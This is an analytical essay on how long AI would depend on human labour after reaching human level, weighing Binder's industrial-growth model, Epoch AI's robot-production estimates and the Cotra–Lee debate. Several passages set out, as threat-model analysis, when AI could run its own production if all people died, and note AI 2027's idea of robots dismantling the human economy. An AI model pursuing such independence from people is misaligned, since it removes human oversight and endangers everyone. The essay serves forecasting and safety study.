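The summary makes one claim more confidently than the series does, that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In the detailed calculation, that rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants are run as they are now. Doubling in two years would still be extraordinarily fast, but early robots may well cost ten times the assumed amount, and the longer doubling time could add years to a build-up of several doublings.

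### The first doubling takes longer

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. To reach that mix, the United States would have to raise machinery from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. This would take time, because making more machinery requires machinery.

The two-industry example shows the effect. Suppose the economy starts with 100 units of power a year, of which households use 90, and makes 40 machines a year. It owns 320 machines, so 32 of the 40 new ones replace worn-out machines and only eight add to the stock. If households keep using 90 units and everything else goes into growth, power output rises like this:

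| Power output | Time from the start | Time for this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 400 | 7 years | 1.6 years |
| 800 | 8.2 years | 1.2 years |

Under the same rules, the economy still ends up doubling every year. The first doubling takes more than five years only because so few machines make other machines at the start.

Binder modelled this transition for the real economy with a simpler set of 71 industries. In the model, a planner chooses how much each industry should produce and where to install new equipment, while people consume at least as much as they do now. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already a large industry and each power station needs a lot of equipment. Under the most favourable assumptions, with plants running day and night, no construction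 delays and no rise in consumption, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. With a one-year delay and only 30% of output reinvested, it takes 6.7 years.

Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. Much of the economy's capital is housing, which is little use for building factories, and people still need most of the rest. This counts against the suggestion in *AI 2027* that robots could speed up their early growth by dismantling the human economy, at least while somebody is protecting people's living standards.

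The number of robots is probably a better guide than the electricity supply to how long AI would still need people. AI could become self-sufficient without doubling the power supply, as long as robots could run the existing power stations. If everyone died, as in Cotra's test, the electricity that households use would also become available. In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years if plants run day and night. He estimates that one robot does the work of about four full-time workers, so 20 million could replace about 80 million people. Cotra's guess is that there are tens of millions of people in the AI production stack.

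On these numbers, AI might need people for only about four years after reaching human level. But many of the robots would be building new factories instead of maintaining old ones. The model also assumes that robots can do every job from the first day and that investors start funding them at once. Binder accepts that a slow start would add time.

He also notes that the economy will probably be partly automated before human-level AI arrives, which would shorten the transition, especially in a slow takeoff. In the two-industry example, starting with twice as many machine makers, and the power plants to supply them, cuts the time to reach 200 units of power from 5.4 years to three. Binder leaves out superintelligence, so his calculation can't be used to estimate how much time a superintelligence could save after a fast takeoff.

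### Cheaper factories and disposable solar panels

All these figures assume the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive. In a later part of the series, Binder looks at how those methods would change in an economy with cheap robot labour. Such an economy could do without offices and drivers' cabs, and it could build equipment that wears out sooner, since making a machine last 30 years wastes material when output doubles every year. Some older methods would also become attractive again. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment might be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery.

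Together, these changes bring the doubling time down to between four and eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the first because Binder used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become, and no measurements support those figures. He thinks the individual figures are rough but trusts the total more.

A commenter had made a cruder calculation for a self-copying machine shop and got a doubling time of about five weeks, mostly by making everything five times smaller. Many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, though ovens and electric motors do not.

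To find out how much faster better technology could make growth, Binder uses payback times. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. If the payback time is *T*, then:

*g* ≤ 1/*T*

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules of energy to make and generates 10 a day. It takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it. An economy powered by such panels can't grow by more than 10% a day, so it needs at least a week to double, even if energy is the only thing limiting its growth.

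Energy has the longest payback time of any industry. In an economy that ran on today's solar panels, the payback time would be about 1.6 years for electricity, about a month for machine tools, and less than three weeks for steel. A better energy system would therefore remove the tightest limit on growth, but other limits would remain. In a version of the model that still uses fossil fuels, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

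Binder then designed a solar power system that would copy itself as fast as possible. The panel would be a thin plastic film, more like the sheeting farmers lay over soil than an ordinary solar panel. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. The film would last one year instead of 25, but that is long enough if the energy supply doubles every few weeks. Batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium cables would carry it up to 1,000 kilometres.

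With storage and cables of that length, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as it took to build. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and materials take time to process. After allowing for both, Binder gets a minimum doubling time of 16 days. His four designs range from 9 to 23 days, and long transport delays could raise the doubling time to about a month.

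This limit is for an economy after decades of engineering advances. The panels depend on perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers do not yet use at this scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder also assumes that trucks and other transport equipment would recover the energy used to make them in one-nineteenth of the time today's equipment takes. More importantly, the limit applies only to energy. He thinks robots and silicon chips might hold growth back more, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and he found their limits harder to work out from basic physics. The design shows that a shortage of energy need not keep AI dependent on people for long, but it doesn't help predict how soon robots could run a chip factory.

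### Objections and replies

Some work may prove impossible to automate, but Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Suppose 100 workers are split evenly across 20 tasks, with five on each. Once machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 100 people can do the remaining one, 20 times as many as before. Binder expects somebody to have automated the last tasks by the time the economy has grown that much.

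Many economists are less optimistic about the last tasks. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the "weak links" in production limit total output. In their model, freezing the set of automated tasks drastically slows productivity growth, even though the machines already in use keep getting better. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes figures from their paper suggesting that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100.

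Binder's reply is reasonable about growth, since a limit at 20 times today's output would still allow an enormous industrial expansion. It is less reassuring about skills, because a former accountant could probably learn to lay cables quickly but not to tune a lithography machine.

His reply, however, suggests that the interval could be longer. If people still did one task in 20, the economy could grow twentyfold, but it would stop if they all died and so would fail Cotra's test. In the version of the transition model where plants run as they do now, electricity output would take a little over nine years to grow that much. AI could depend on people for all of that time without a labour shortage pushing companies to automate the last jobs.

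Binder argues that slow adoption of AI by companies would only delay the explosion. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. In one of his examples, investors put only 0.1% of GDP into a fully automated sector, and output doubles in about twelve years, compared with about five if they put in 13%.

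That is a good answer to the question of when the explosion will happen. But every year of slow adoption after human-level AI arrives adds a year to the time it still needs people to run its hardware. The difference between five and twelve years is large for this question, even if it hardly matters to a forecast for the century.

Binder expects regulation to slow the build-up but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and a country that refused them would fall far behind one that didn't. For regulation to stop the build-up, every country would have to refuse permanently, even as the possible gains kept growing. This argument is convincing for ordinary robot factories but weaker for the AI production stack, because a permissive country would still need chipmaking equipment that only a few companies elsewhere make, and those companies' governments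 could block its export.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want so much output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on whether the local animals want the products. Binder answers that competition between countries could drive the growth. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output after two years. A government that feared its rival might accept low consumption for that long, though people would have to put up with it.

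Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on a forum in September 2026, made the more general criticism that the work showed an industrial explosion was possible but revealed "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the calculation assumes that machines can do all the work. Binder describes the usual prediction of slow growth as a prediction that they won't. He says it may be right, but that it is a claim about technology, not economics. In 2023, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The evidence on AI has changed a great deal since then, but input-output tables would not help update that estimate.

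### Can dollars measure a lithography machine?

An input-output table records how much an industry spends on each input, which can be very different from how much output the industry would lose without that input. Suppose every machine in the two-industry example also needs a special lens that costs almost nothing to make. Adding the lens to the equations hardly changes the calculated growth rate. But if lens production could double only every three years, the whole economy would eventually grow no faster than that, however much power it had. And if robots couldn't make the lens at all, the economy would start to shrink once stocks ran out.

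The equations treat the lens as essential, because each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions. The problem is that they also assume every industry can expand as long as it gets enough inputs. The purchase price of a lithography machine covers the steel, glass and labour that went into it, but doesn't show how long a new group of workers, human or robotic, would take to learn to build one.

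Chip factories are also hard to distinguish in this data. Equipment figures are available for only about 70 broad industry groups, so Binder gives each detailed industry its group's average equipment per dollar of output. Chip factories therefore get about the same figure as the rest of the electronics industry. The model also leaves out foreign trade, so in effect it assumes American industry already knows how to make Dutch lithography machines. In 2017, chipmakers had not yet begun mass production with extreme ultraviolet light.

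When the first part of the series came out, one commenter thought that doubling the production of advanced chips was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder was sceptical because chips account for a small share of the equipment the economy would need, and an industry with long lead times can make up for them by building more at once. But he hadn't investigated in detail, and he said he might be missing a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector". Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in large numbers because they don't need extreme ultraviolet machines. An AI that could run on those might avoid the problem, but it would use more electricity.

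The later parts of the series use more detailed delays, including about 90 days to process an advanced wafer. They count production time but not the time customers wait in a queue. Leaving out the queues suits an economy that has already built enough capacity, but customers would have to queue during the transition. Binder assumes that AI could cut the processing time to a third.

Even then, engineers at a new chip factory have to learn how to make chips that work. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out that thousands of process steps interact in ways nobody fully understands, so engineers have to run real wafers to find out what causes defects. If a factory needed, for illustration, ten rounds of test wafers, each planned from the results of the last, they would take about two and a half years at 90 days a round, or ten months at 30. Binder said that separating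 chips from the rest of the electronics industry should be easy, and it would give a better estimate of what their equipment costs, but the number of rounds would have to come from people who have started up chip factories.

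## Epoch AI's estimate of how fast robots could be built

In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years. In April 2026, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain and the forecaster Yann Rivière estimated how many robots real factories and suppliers could make, and how quickly, if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that money would be no obstacle and that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would still be in charge.

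### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's starting point is the number of robots the world already makes:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

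If the trend in humanoid robot production continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Epoch AI doubts this projection, because doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from 500,000. Humanoids also can't do much useful work yet, so most buyers want them for research or marketing, and that demand could run out. The trend is still some evidence of fast growth, because humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at this stage, and manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines.

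Quadrupeds are probably a better guide because companies buy them for jobs such as inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600, less than a tenth of what Boston Dynamics charges. Robotic arms show how growth can slow later on. Factories were already buying close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s, and sales have mostly grown slowly since, apart from a surge in the 2010s as Chinese manufacturing expanded.

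Humanoid production grew a little more slowly in 2026 than the six-month trend suggests. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and expected more than 50,000 for the full year. That would be about three times the 2025 figure, which means doubling every seven or eight months. A Russian news report, ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), gives the firm's third-quarter count as more than 16,000, about as many as in all of 2025.

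Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one count as low as 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. At the current rate of growth, though, shipments would rise from the lower figure to the higher one in only about five months.

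More than 60% of the humanoid robots in Counterpoint Research's first-half count went into entertainment, research or producing training data. Another 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. Much of the recent growth has come from shops, theme parks and public transport, so the number of humanoids doing factory work may be rising more slowly than total shipments.

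### What a sudden rise in demand can do

To estimate how much faster robot production could grow, Epoch AI looked at times when a war or other emergency had suddenly raised demand for complicated goods. It compared how many times larger output became each year before and after the shock:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
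| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

Epoch AI took a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases it considered most comparable and multiplied robots' annual growth by it. Quadruped production, for example, doubles every ten months, so it grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2-fold growth, or a doubling about every seven months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1-fold growth, or a doubling every five months. Epoch AI's own range for the doubling time is 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

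For humanoids, Epoch AI assumed that growth would slow to one doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 a year. That looks about right so far, since production would reach about 230,000 a year by then if it doubled every nine months from its level in the third quarter of 2026. A demand shock at the end of 2027 would raise growth from 2.5-fold a year to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years later, factories would be making roughly 10–30 million humanoids a year.

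The range depends a lot on which cases count as comparable. With the Ukrainian drone ratio of 1.2, wheeled robots would take nearly two years to double, even though workshops can make drones without a purpose-built factory. The rubber industry grew much faster after its shock, but it started from almost nothing and still took four years to build, even with heavy government funding.

It is also unclear whether a wartime comparison is too optimistic. A robot that could replace a manual worker would be worth far more to the economy than a fighter plane, so companies would have stronger reasons to clear every obstacle. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and something similar might happen with robots. Epoch AI released a series of robotics questions on Metaculus with the study. In early December 2026, forecasters there gave an 80% chance that a state or organisation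 would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031, though only 31 people had contributed.

### Factories

Even with unlimited money, companies need time to build factories, install equipment and get production working. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Epoch AI expects a robot factory to take six to nine months in China with unlimited money, compared with the usual 10 to 12, and two years or more in most Western countries. Until the first new factories open, production can't rise much above its existing trend.

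Western companies could save time by converting car plants to make robots. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a factory in Louisville from petrol to electric cars, and Epoch AI thinks a full conversion could take six to ten months. *AI 2027* also relies on converting car plants.

Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Epoch AI based this estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory belonging to the American company Agility. Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year there, and Epoch AI assumed it would achieve 60% of that. RoboFab currently makes between 150 and 500 a year, so its output would have to rise at least 12-fold. Its output per square foot would then be close to that of a car factory, so an increase that large isn't absurd.

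Building those 20 plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. If the plants needed as many workers per square foot as Agility plans for RoboFab, running them would take nearly 800,000, although large plants usually need fewer per square foot. Even that many would be a small share of the world's factory workers. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and companies could train people while the factories were being built.

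### Reducers

Most robot parts are already plentiful. For example, building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes. Precision reducers are the main exception.

An electric motor spins fast but has little turning force, or torque, while a robot's knee has to turn slowly and hold up a heavy body. A reducer is a compact set of gears between the two that trades speed for torque. A 100-to-1 reducer turns 3,000 revolutions a minute at the motor into 30 at the joint and, ignoring friction, multiplies the torque by 100. A humanoid needs a reducer at every major joint, or 20 to 40 altogether.

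Epoch AI's standard humanoid uses six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids

The ceiling of 500,000 a year is about 30 times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025, but only about eight times the rate at which they were shipping in the third quarter of 2026. The ceiling assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, leaving none for other machines, so the practical limit is lower.

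More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Epoch AI thinks such designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If demand for planetary and cycloidal reducers tripled too, the ceiling would fall to about 170,000 robots a year. In practice, most of the extra reducers would be tiny ones for fingers, and existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of them. Epoch AI doubts that this would hold production back much, because warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such dexterous hands. But robots would probably need them to replace the technicians in data centres and chip factories.

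Reducers are at least much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres, and they don't need clean rooms. Based on suppliers' current plans, Epoch AI expects output to at least double from today's level by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. After a demand shock, a 10- to 30-fold increase would be plausible, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

Other parts would then become scarce too. Existing supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would each be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids. Supplies of planetary roller screws would be enough for about 1.5 million. These figures are probably too low because manufacturers publish little data. Still, making ten million humanoids a year would require expanding several industries at once.

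The supply chain is also concentrated in China. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that share for the first half of 2026, and forecasters on Metaculus expect Chinese companies to supply about two-thirds of precision reducers by the end of 2030. The six-to-nine-month factories would therefore be in China, which would favor Chinese AI. An American AI company might have to buy Chinese parts or wait for Western factories.

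### If demand jumped at the end of 2027

Epoch AI combined these limits to estimate how many humanoids a year the world could be making by the end of 2030, if demand jumped at the end of 2027:

- 1.5–3 million a year is clearly achievable.
- 5–10 million is plausible if reducer production expands aggressively and several waves of factories open on time.
- More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably simple hands.

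This is lower than the 10–30 million that the historical comparison suggests, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. The lowest range needs little more than the reducers that suppliers already plan to make. The research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026), thinks shipments of advanced robots could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. That is a market forecast, so it doesn't assume a sudden leap in ability.

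### When there would be 1, 10 and 100 million humanoids

Epoch AI estimates yearly production, but the length of the interval depends more on how many robots exist. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's rates and these assumptions:

- At the end of 2027, 200,000 humanoids exist and factories make 200,000 a year. Recent shipments suggest roughly this many.
- Production stays at that rate through 2028 while companies build factories.
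- It then grows by a constant percentage until it reaches 2, 7.5 or 15 million a year at the end of 2030.
- After that, yearly production doubles either every year or every two years.
- No robots wear out.

If *S* is the number of robots at the end of 2030, *P* is yearly production then and *D* is the doubling time in years, the number of robots *t* years later is:

*S* + (*P* × *D* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*D*) − 1)

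Where the table gives two dates, the first is for one-year doublings and the second for two-year doublings.

| Production at the end of 2030 | Robots at the end of 2030 | 1 million robots | 10 million robots | 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million a year | 2 million | Spring 2030 | Late 2032 or mid-2033 | Early 2036 or spring 2039 |
| 7.5 million a year | 4.4 million | Early 2030 | Summer 2031 in both cases | Spring 2034 or late 2035 |
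| 15 million a year | 7.3 million | Late 2029 | Early 2031 in both cases | Mid-2033 or spring 2034 |

The world would have ten million humanoids three to five and a half years after the demand shock, and 100 million after five to eleven years. The time to reach ten million depends mostly on how quickly the first factories and reducer plants open, and hardly at all on the later doubling time. If robots lasted only five years, the slowest case would reach 100 million about half a year later.

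Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers in the production stack falls between the two totals. Ten million robots might be enough if each one did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, and if they were the right kind and in the right places.

If the shock came at the end of 2030 instead, as it might in a slower takeoff, suppliers would already have about four times today's reducer capacity under their existing plans alone.

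### Robots that build robots, and superintelligent managers

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out two things that would make production faster. The first is that robots could help build more robots, by speeding up construction, making components and generating training data for better robots. Epoch AI expects this to matter only after the first few waves of production, since a few thousand robots can't do much to speed up a worldwide industry.

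The saving in labour alone might be small at first. At two million humanoids a year, factories would need about three weeks to make enough to fill the 120,000 jobs in Epoch AI's estimate for running the 20 large plants. But a shortage of workers isn't the main problem in the study. Robots would save more time if they could build factories faster or run reducer plants all night. Binder's calculation suggests that a fully automated economy could eventually double in about a year, so the one-year doublings in the table are more realistic if robots take over the suppliers as well.

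Epoch AI also didn't consider what superintelligent managers could do. In *AI 2027*, such managers raise output to a million robots a month one year after superintelligence arrives. Epoch AI considers that rate, 12 million a year, somewhere between plausible and very lucky after three years, though the scenario's figure also includes vehicles and assembly-line machines. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* guesses that the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter argues that good management can clearly overcome some bottlenecks, because SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin.

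A fivefold difference between companies is a good reason to think Epoch AI's estimate is too slow for a superintelligence, but it is much weaker support for a billion robots. Going from 200,000 robots a year to a billion would take more than 12 doublings, or about one a month for a year. With Epoch AI's standard design, it would also take around 22 billion precision reducers a year, and the world makes about 17 million.

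The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks forecasters make the opposite mistake. He argues that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than getting it to work for the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume supply chains and customer support will develop on their own. Epoch AI considers supply chains but says little about installing and maintaining the robots. Accounting for that work would make its estimate slower, because robots are no use while they wait for repairs.

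### Hands and general-purpose control

All these estimates start from the point when robots can do most manual work, which they couldn't yet do in 2026. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed what autonomous robots could do in February of that year. Robots were picking items in warehouses with over 99% reliability, but most other manual work was still confined to laboratories. The biggest problem was that robots struggled with objects and places they hadn't trained on. For example, a robot that had learned to open one lock might not be able to open another.

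Connecting cables is a useful test because it is much of what data-centre technicians do. Robots in one experiment inserted four types of rigid connector every time, but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL reports that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. But no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case, where there is little room and the robot can't see easily. Furniture assembly was further behind. In the best demonstration, a robot positioned the planks and a person screwed them together.

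Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. They don't consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But at those speeds, a robot working 20 hours does only as much as a person does in two to seven. Ten million such robots would replace fewer than ten million full-time workers, whereas Binder's assumption implies 40 million.

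Roboticists disagree about how much of this is due to the robots' hands. Cotra and Lee discussed the possibility that the thumbs lack dexterity and that the robots get too little feedback from touch. Lee thought the humanoids now on sale were much worse than people at handling objects. But Epoch AI points out that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers and better software. Cotra suspects that software is the main problem, in which case better AI would help at once. If the hands are the main problem, factories would have to make new robots, and the existing ones would be much less useful.

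AI has begun to help with the software. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes an NVIDIA project in which AI coding agents improved the control programs of real robots. Groups of eight agents found good solutions sooner than smaller groups. But the robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code and fixed bugs. When more robots were added, each robot was idle for more of the time.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect robots to take several more years to become good enough. In June 2026, they estimated that commercially available robots would be able to build a personal computer in August 2030. In early December, their estimate for when robots could build a small house without help was August 2032. Fewer than 20 people answered each question. If these forecasts are right, robots good enough to set off Epoch AI's demand shock are unlikely to arrive by the end of 2027, unless human-level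 AI arrives first and learns to control robots much sooner.

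## Cotra and Lee on when AI could do without people

Much of Cotra and Lee's disagreement is about how soon robots will be good enough to replace people. They began arguing on Twitter and continued in the conversation that Collier moderated for the magazine Asterisk in June 2026. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of this within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

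Cotra and Lee disagree much less about when AI will have the necessary cognitive abilities. Lee wouldn't be surprised if it had them within ten years. If it did, and self-sufficiency took the 50 years he expects, AI would depend on people for about another 40 years. Cotra's dates imply that this period would last one to three years.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) bases her dates on a scale of her own, which measures how much a sector's output would fall if all the people in it stopped work. Farm output would fall by 100%, because tractors don't plant crops by themselves. Taking away the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

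She defines three levels of automation:

- **Adequacy:** machines can just barely produce something without people.
- **Parity:** losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, since a person helping a top chess program can only get in its way.

The table gives an example of each, with normal output set at 100. The farming figures are Cotra's and the others are invented.

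| | Output without people | Output without the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Well under 10 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 5 |

A sector can't reach parity before adequacy. If removing the people would stop all output, removing the AIs can't be worse.

Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency, but it may allow replacement without growth. Suppose chip output fell from ten million a year to 200,000 once there were no people. If a fifth of all chips failed each year, the stock would shrink to one million and stay there, so AI would survive without passing Cotra's test.

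Adequacy is also hard to observe. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI agents left to do AI research alone would probably get stuck, and that progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it. Nobody would remove all the workers from a chip factory to test whether AI could run it, either.

### Cotra's dates

Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. Ryan Greenblatt quotes her medians for the two parity milestones in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post for an AI safety research group. The other four dates are rougher and follow from her description of the steps:

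| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028 | Between about 2031 and mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | About early 2031 | After mid-2032 |

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains why each milestone should lead to the next. At research parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She expects this to speed up progress so much that research supremacy follows within a year. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills, including how to control robots, mine ore and make chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. After that, production would mainly depend on installing the AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

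Building enough machines could easily take longer than Cotra allows. The world would have ten million humanoid robots three to five and a half years after a jump in demand, by Epoch AI's figures. If demand jumped only with research supremacy in early 2031, the world would reach that number between 2034 and 2036. Cotra's mid-2032 date would hold only if the jump came much earlier or far fewer robots were enough. She does expect an early start, and told Lee that her forecast assumes companies will automate physical work and software at the same time.

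Cotra's dates also imply a shorter timeline than the ten years she gave Lee. If her median for production parity is mid-2032, her median for production adequacy can't be later than that. The ten-year figure was probably a cautious round number.

### What the dates imply for the interval

Cotra's medians for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart. The interval from human-level AI to production parity would be shorter, because AI could reach research parity while still worse than people at many other kinds of cognitive work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she expected AI to surpass the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s. That AI could use human labour to build robots, and she thought it might control enough of them to make more of itself "within a year, maybe within a couple years".

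Greenblatt's own medians are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars. He warns that the gap between two medians overstates the typical time between the events. In an invented example, research parity and the step from there to production parity each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, independently of each other. The median for research parity is one year from now. There is only a 36% chance that both steps take one year, so the median for production parity is 11 years from now. The medians are ten years apart, even though the second step will probably take one year.

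The effect can be large. Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and for AI that beats all experts are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects the wait between them to be about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035. If Cotra's gap shrank by the same proportion, it would be little more than a year.

She also seems to expect a shorter interval if powerful AI comes early. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she gave a 5% chance that AI would beat all the top experts by the end of the year and a 2.5% chance that it would be self-sufficient by then. Assuming self-sufficiency requires expert-beating AI, she therefore gave an even chance that AI would be self-sufficient by the end of the year if it had beaten the experts by then.

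### Robot brains, hands and repairs

Lee's much longer interval comes mostly from his doubts about robots. He says dancing is fairly easy for them because it is just physics, but picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Collier mentioned Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the right training data. She had also heard the reply that robots could use different senses, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of cameras.

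If Cotra is right that robots mainly need better AI to control them, signs of it may appear soon. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he is not an extreme optimist.

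Even Lee thinks robots may not need good hands. If robots were cheap and reliable, he said, people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

He is more worried about breakdowns. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth buying. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could put up with this by constantly repairing them. How well that works depends on how long each repair takes. Suppose a robot works *L* hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes *r* hours of another robot's time. The share of robot labour left for other work is:

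1 − *r*/*L*

A robot that works 20 hours a day and breaks down once a week has an *L* of 140. If each repair takes 14 hours of labour, 90% of the robot's labour is left for other work, but if it takes 140 hours, none is left. A fleet of fragile robots could therefore keep an AI going as long as repairs were quick and spare parts were available. But companies wouldn't buy many such robots while they could still hire people, so the AI might not have a large fleet when it needed one.

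Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee said that production and cost become quite predictable at that stage, but ease of repair does not. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots.

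Cotra and Lee do not differ much on how long it would take to scale up robot production. If production started at 1,000 robots a year and doubled annually, it would pass 100 million a year in 17 years, which is within Lee's range of 10 to 20 years. If scaling up accounts for that much of his 50 years, he must expect the prototype to take the other 30 to 40. Evidence that a robot body could match a human one would therefore change his forecast far more than evidence about how quickly factories can expand.

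Lee also raised the possibility that ordinary engineering will never produce such a body. Aircraft outdo birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Steel and plastic also don't heal themselves the way a cut finger does. Matching these abilities might take a different kind of technology and decades of work. Cotra replied that superintelligent AI might go straight to such a technology by directing laboratory research on small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought that clever enough AI would probably find a way, which is one reason he doesn't rule out self-sufficiency.

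### The last 1% of a job

Even good robots might not replace everyone. Lee pointed out that a simple robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person puts the box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job this way, hire someone for the rest, and then expand the operation.

Growth in the production stack could leave AI needing as many people as before, even after machines take over most of the work. Suppose 30 million people work in the stack and machines take over 99% of each job. The same output would need only 300,000 people. But if the stack then grew a hundredfold, it would need 30 million again.

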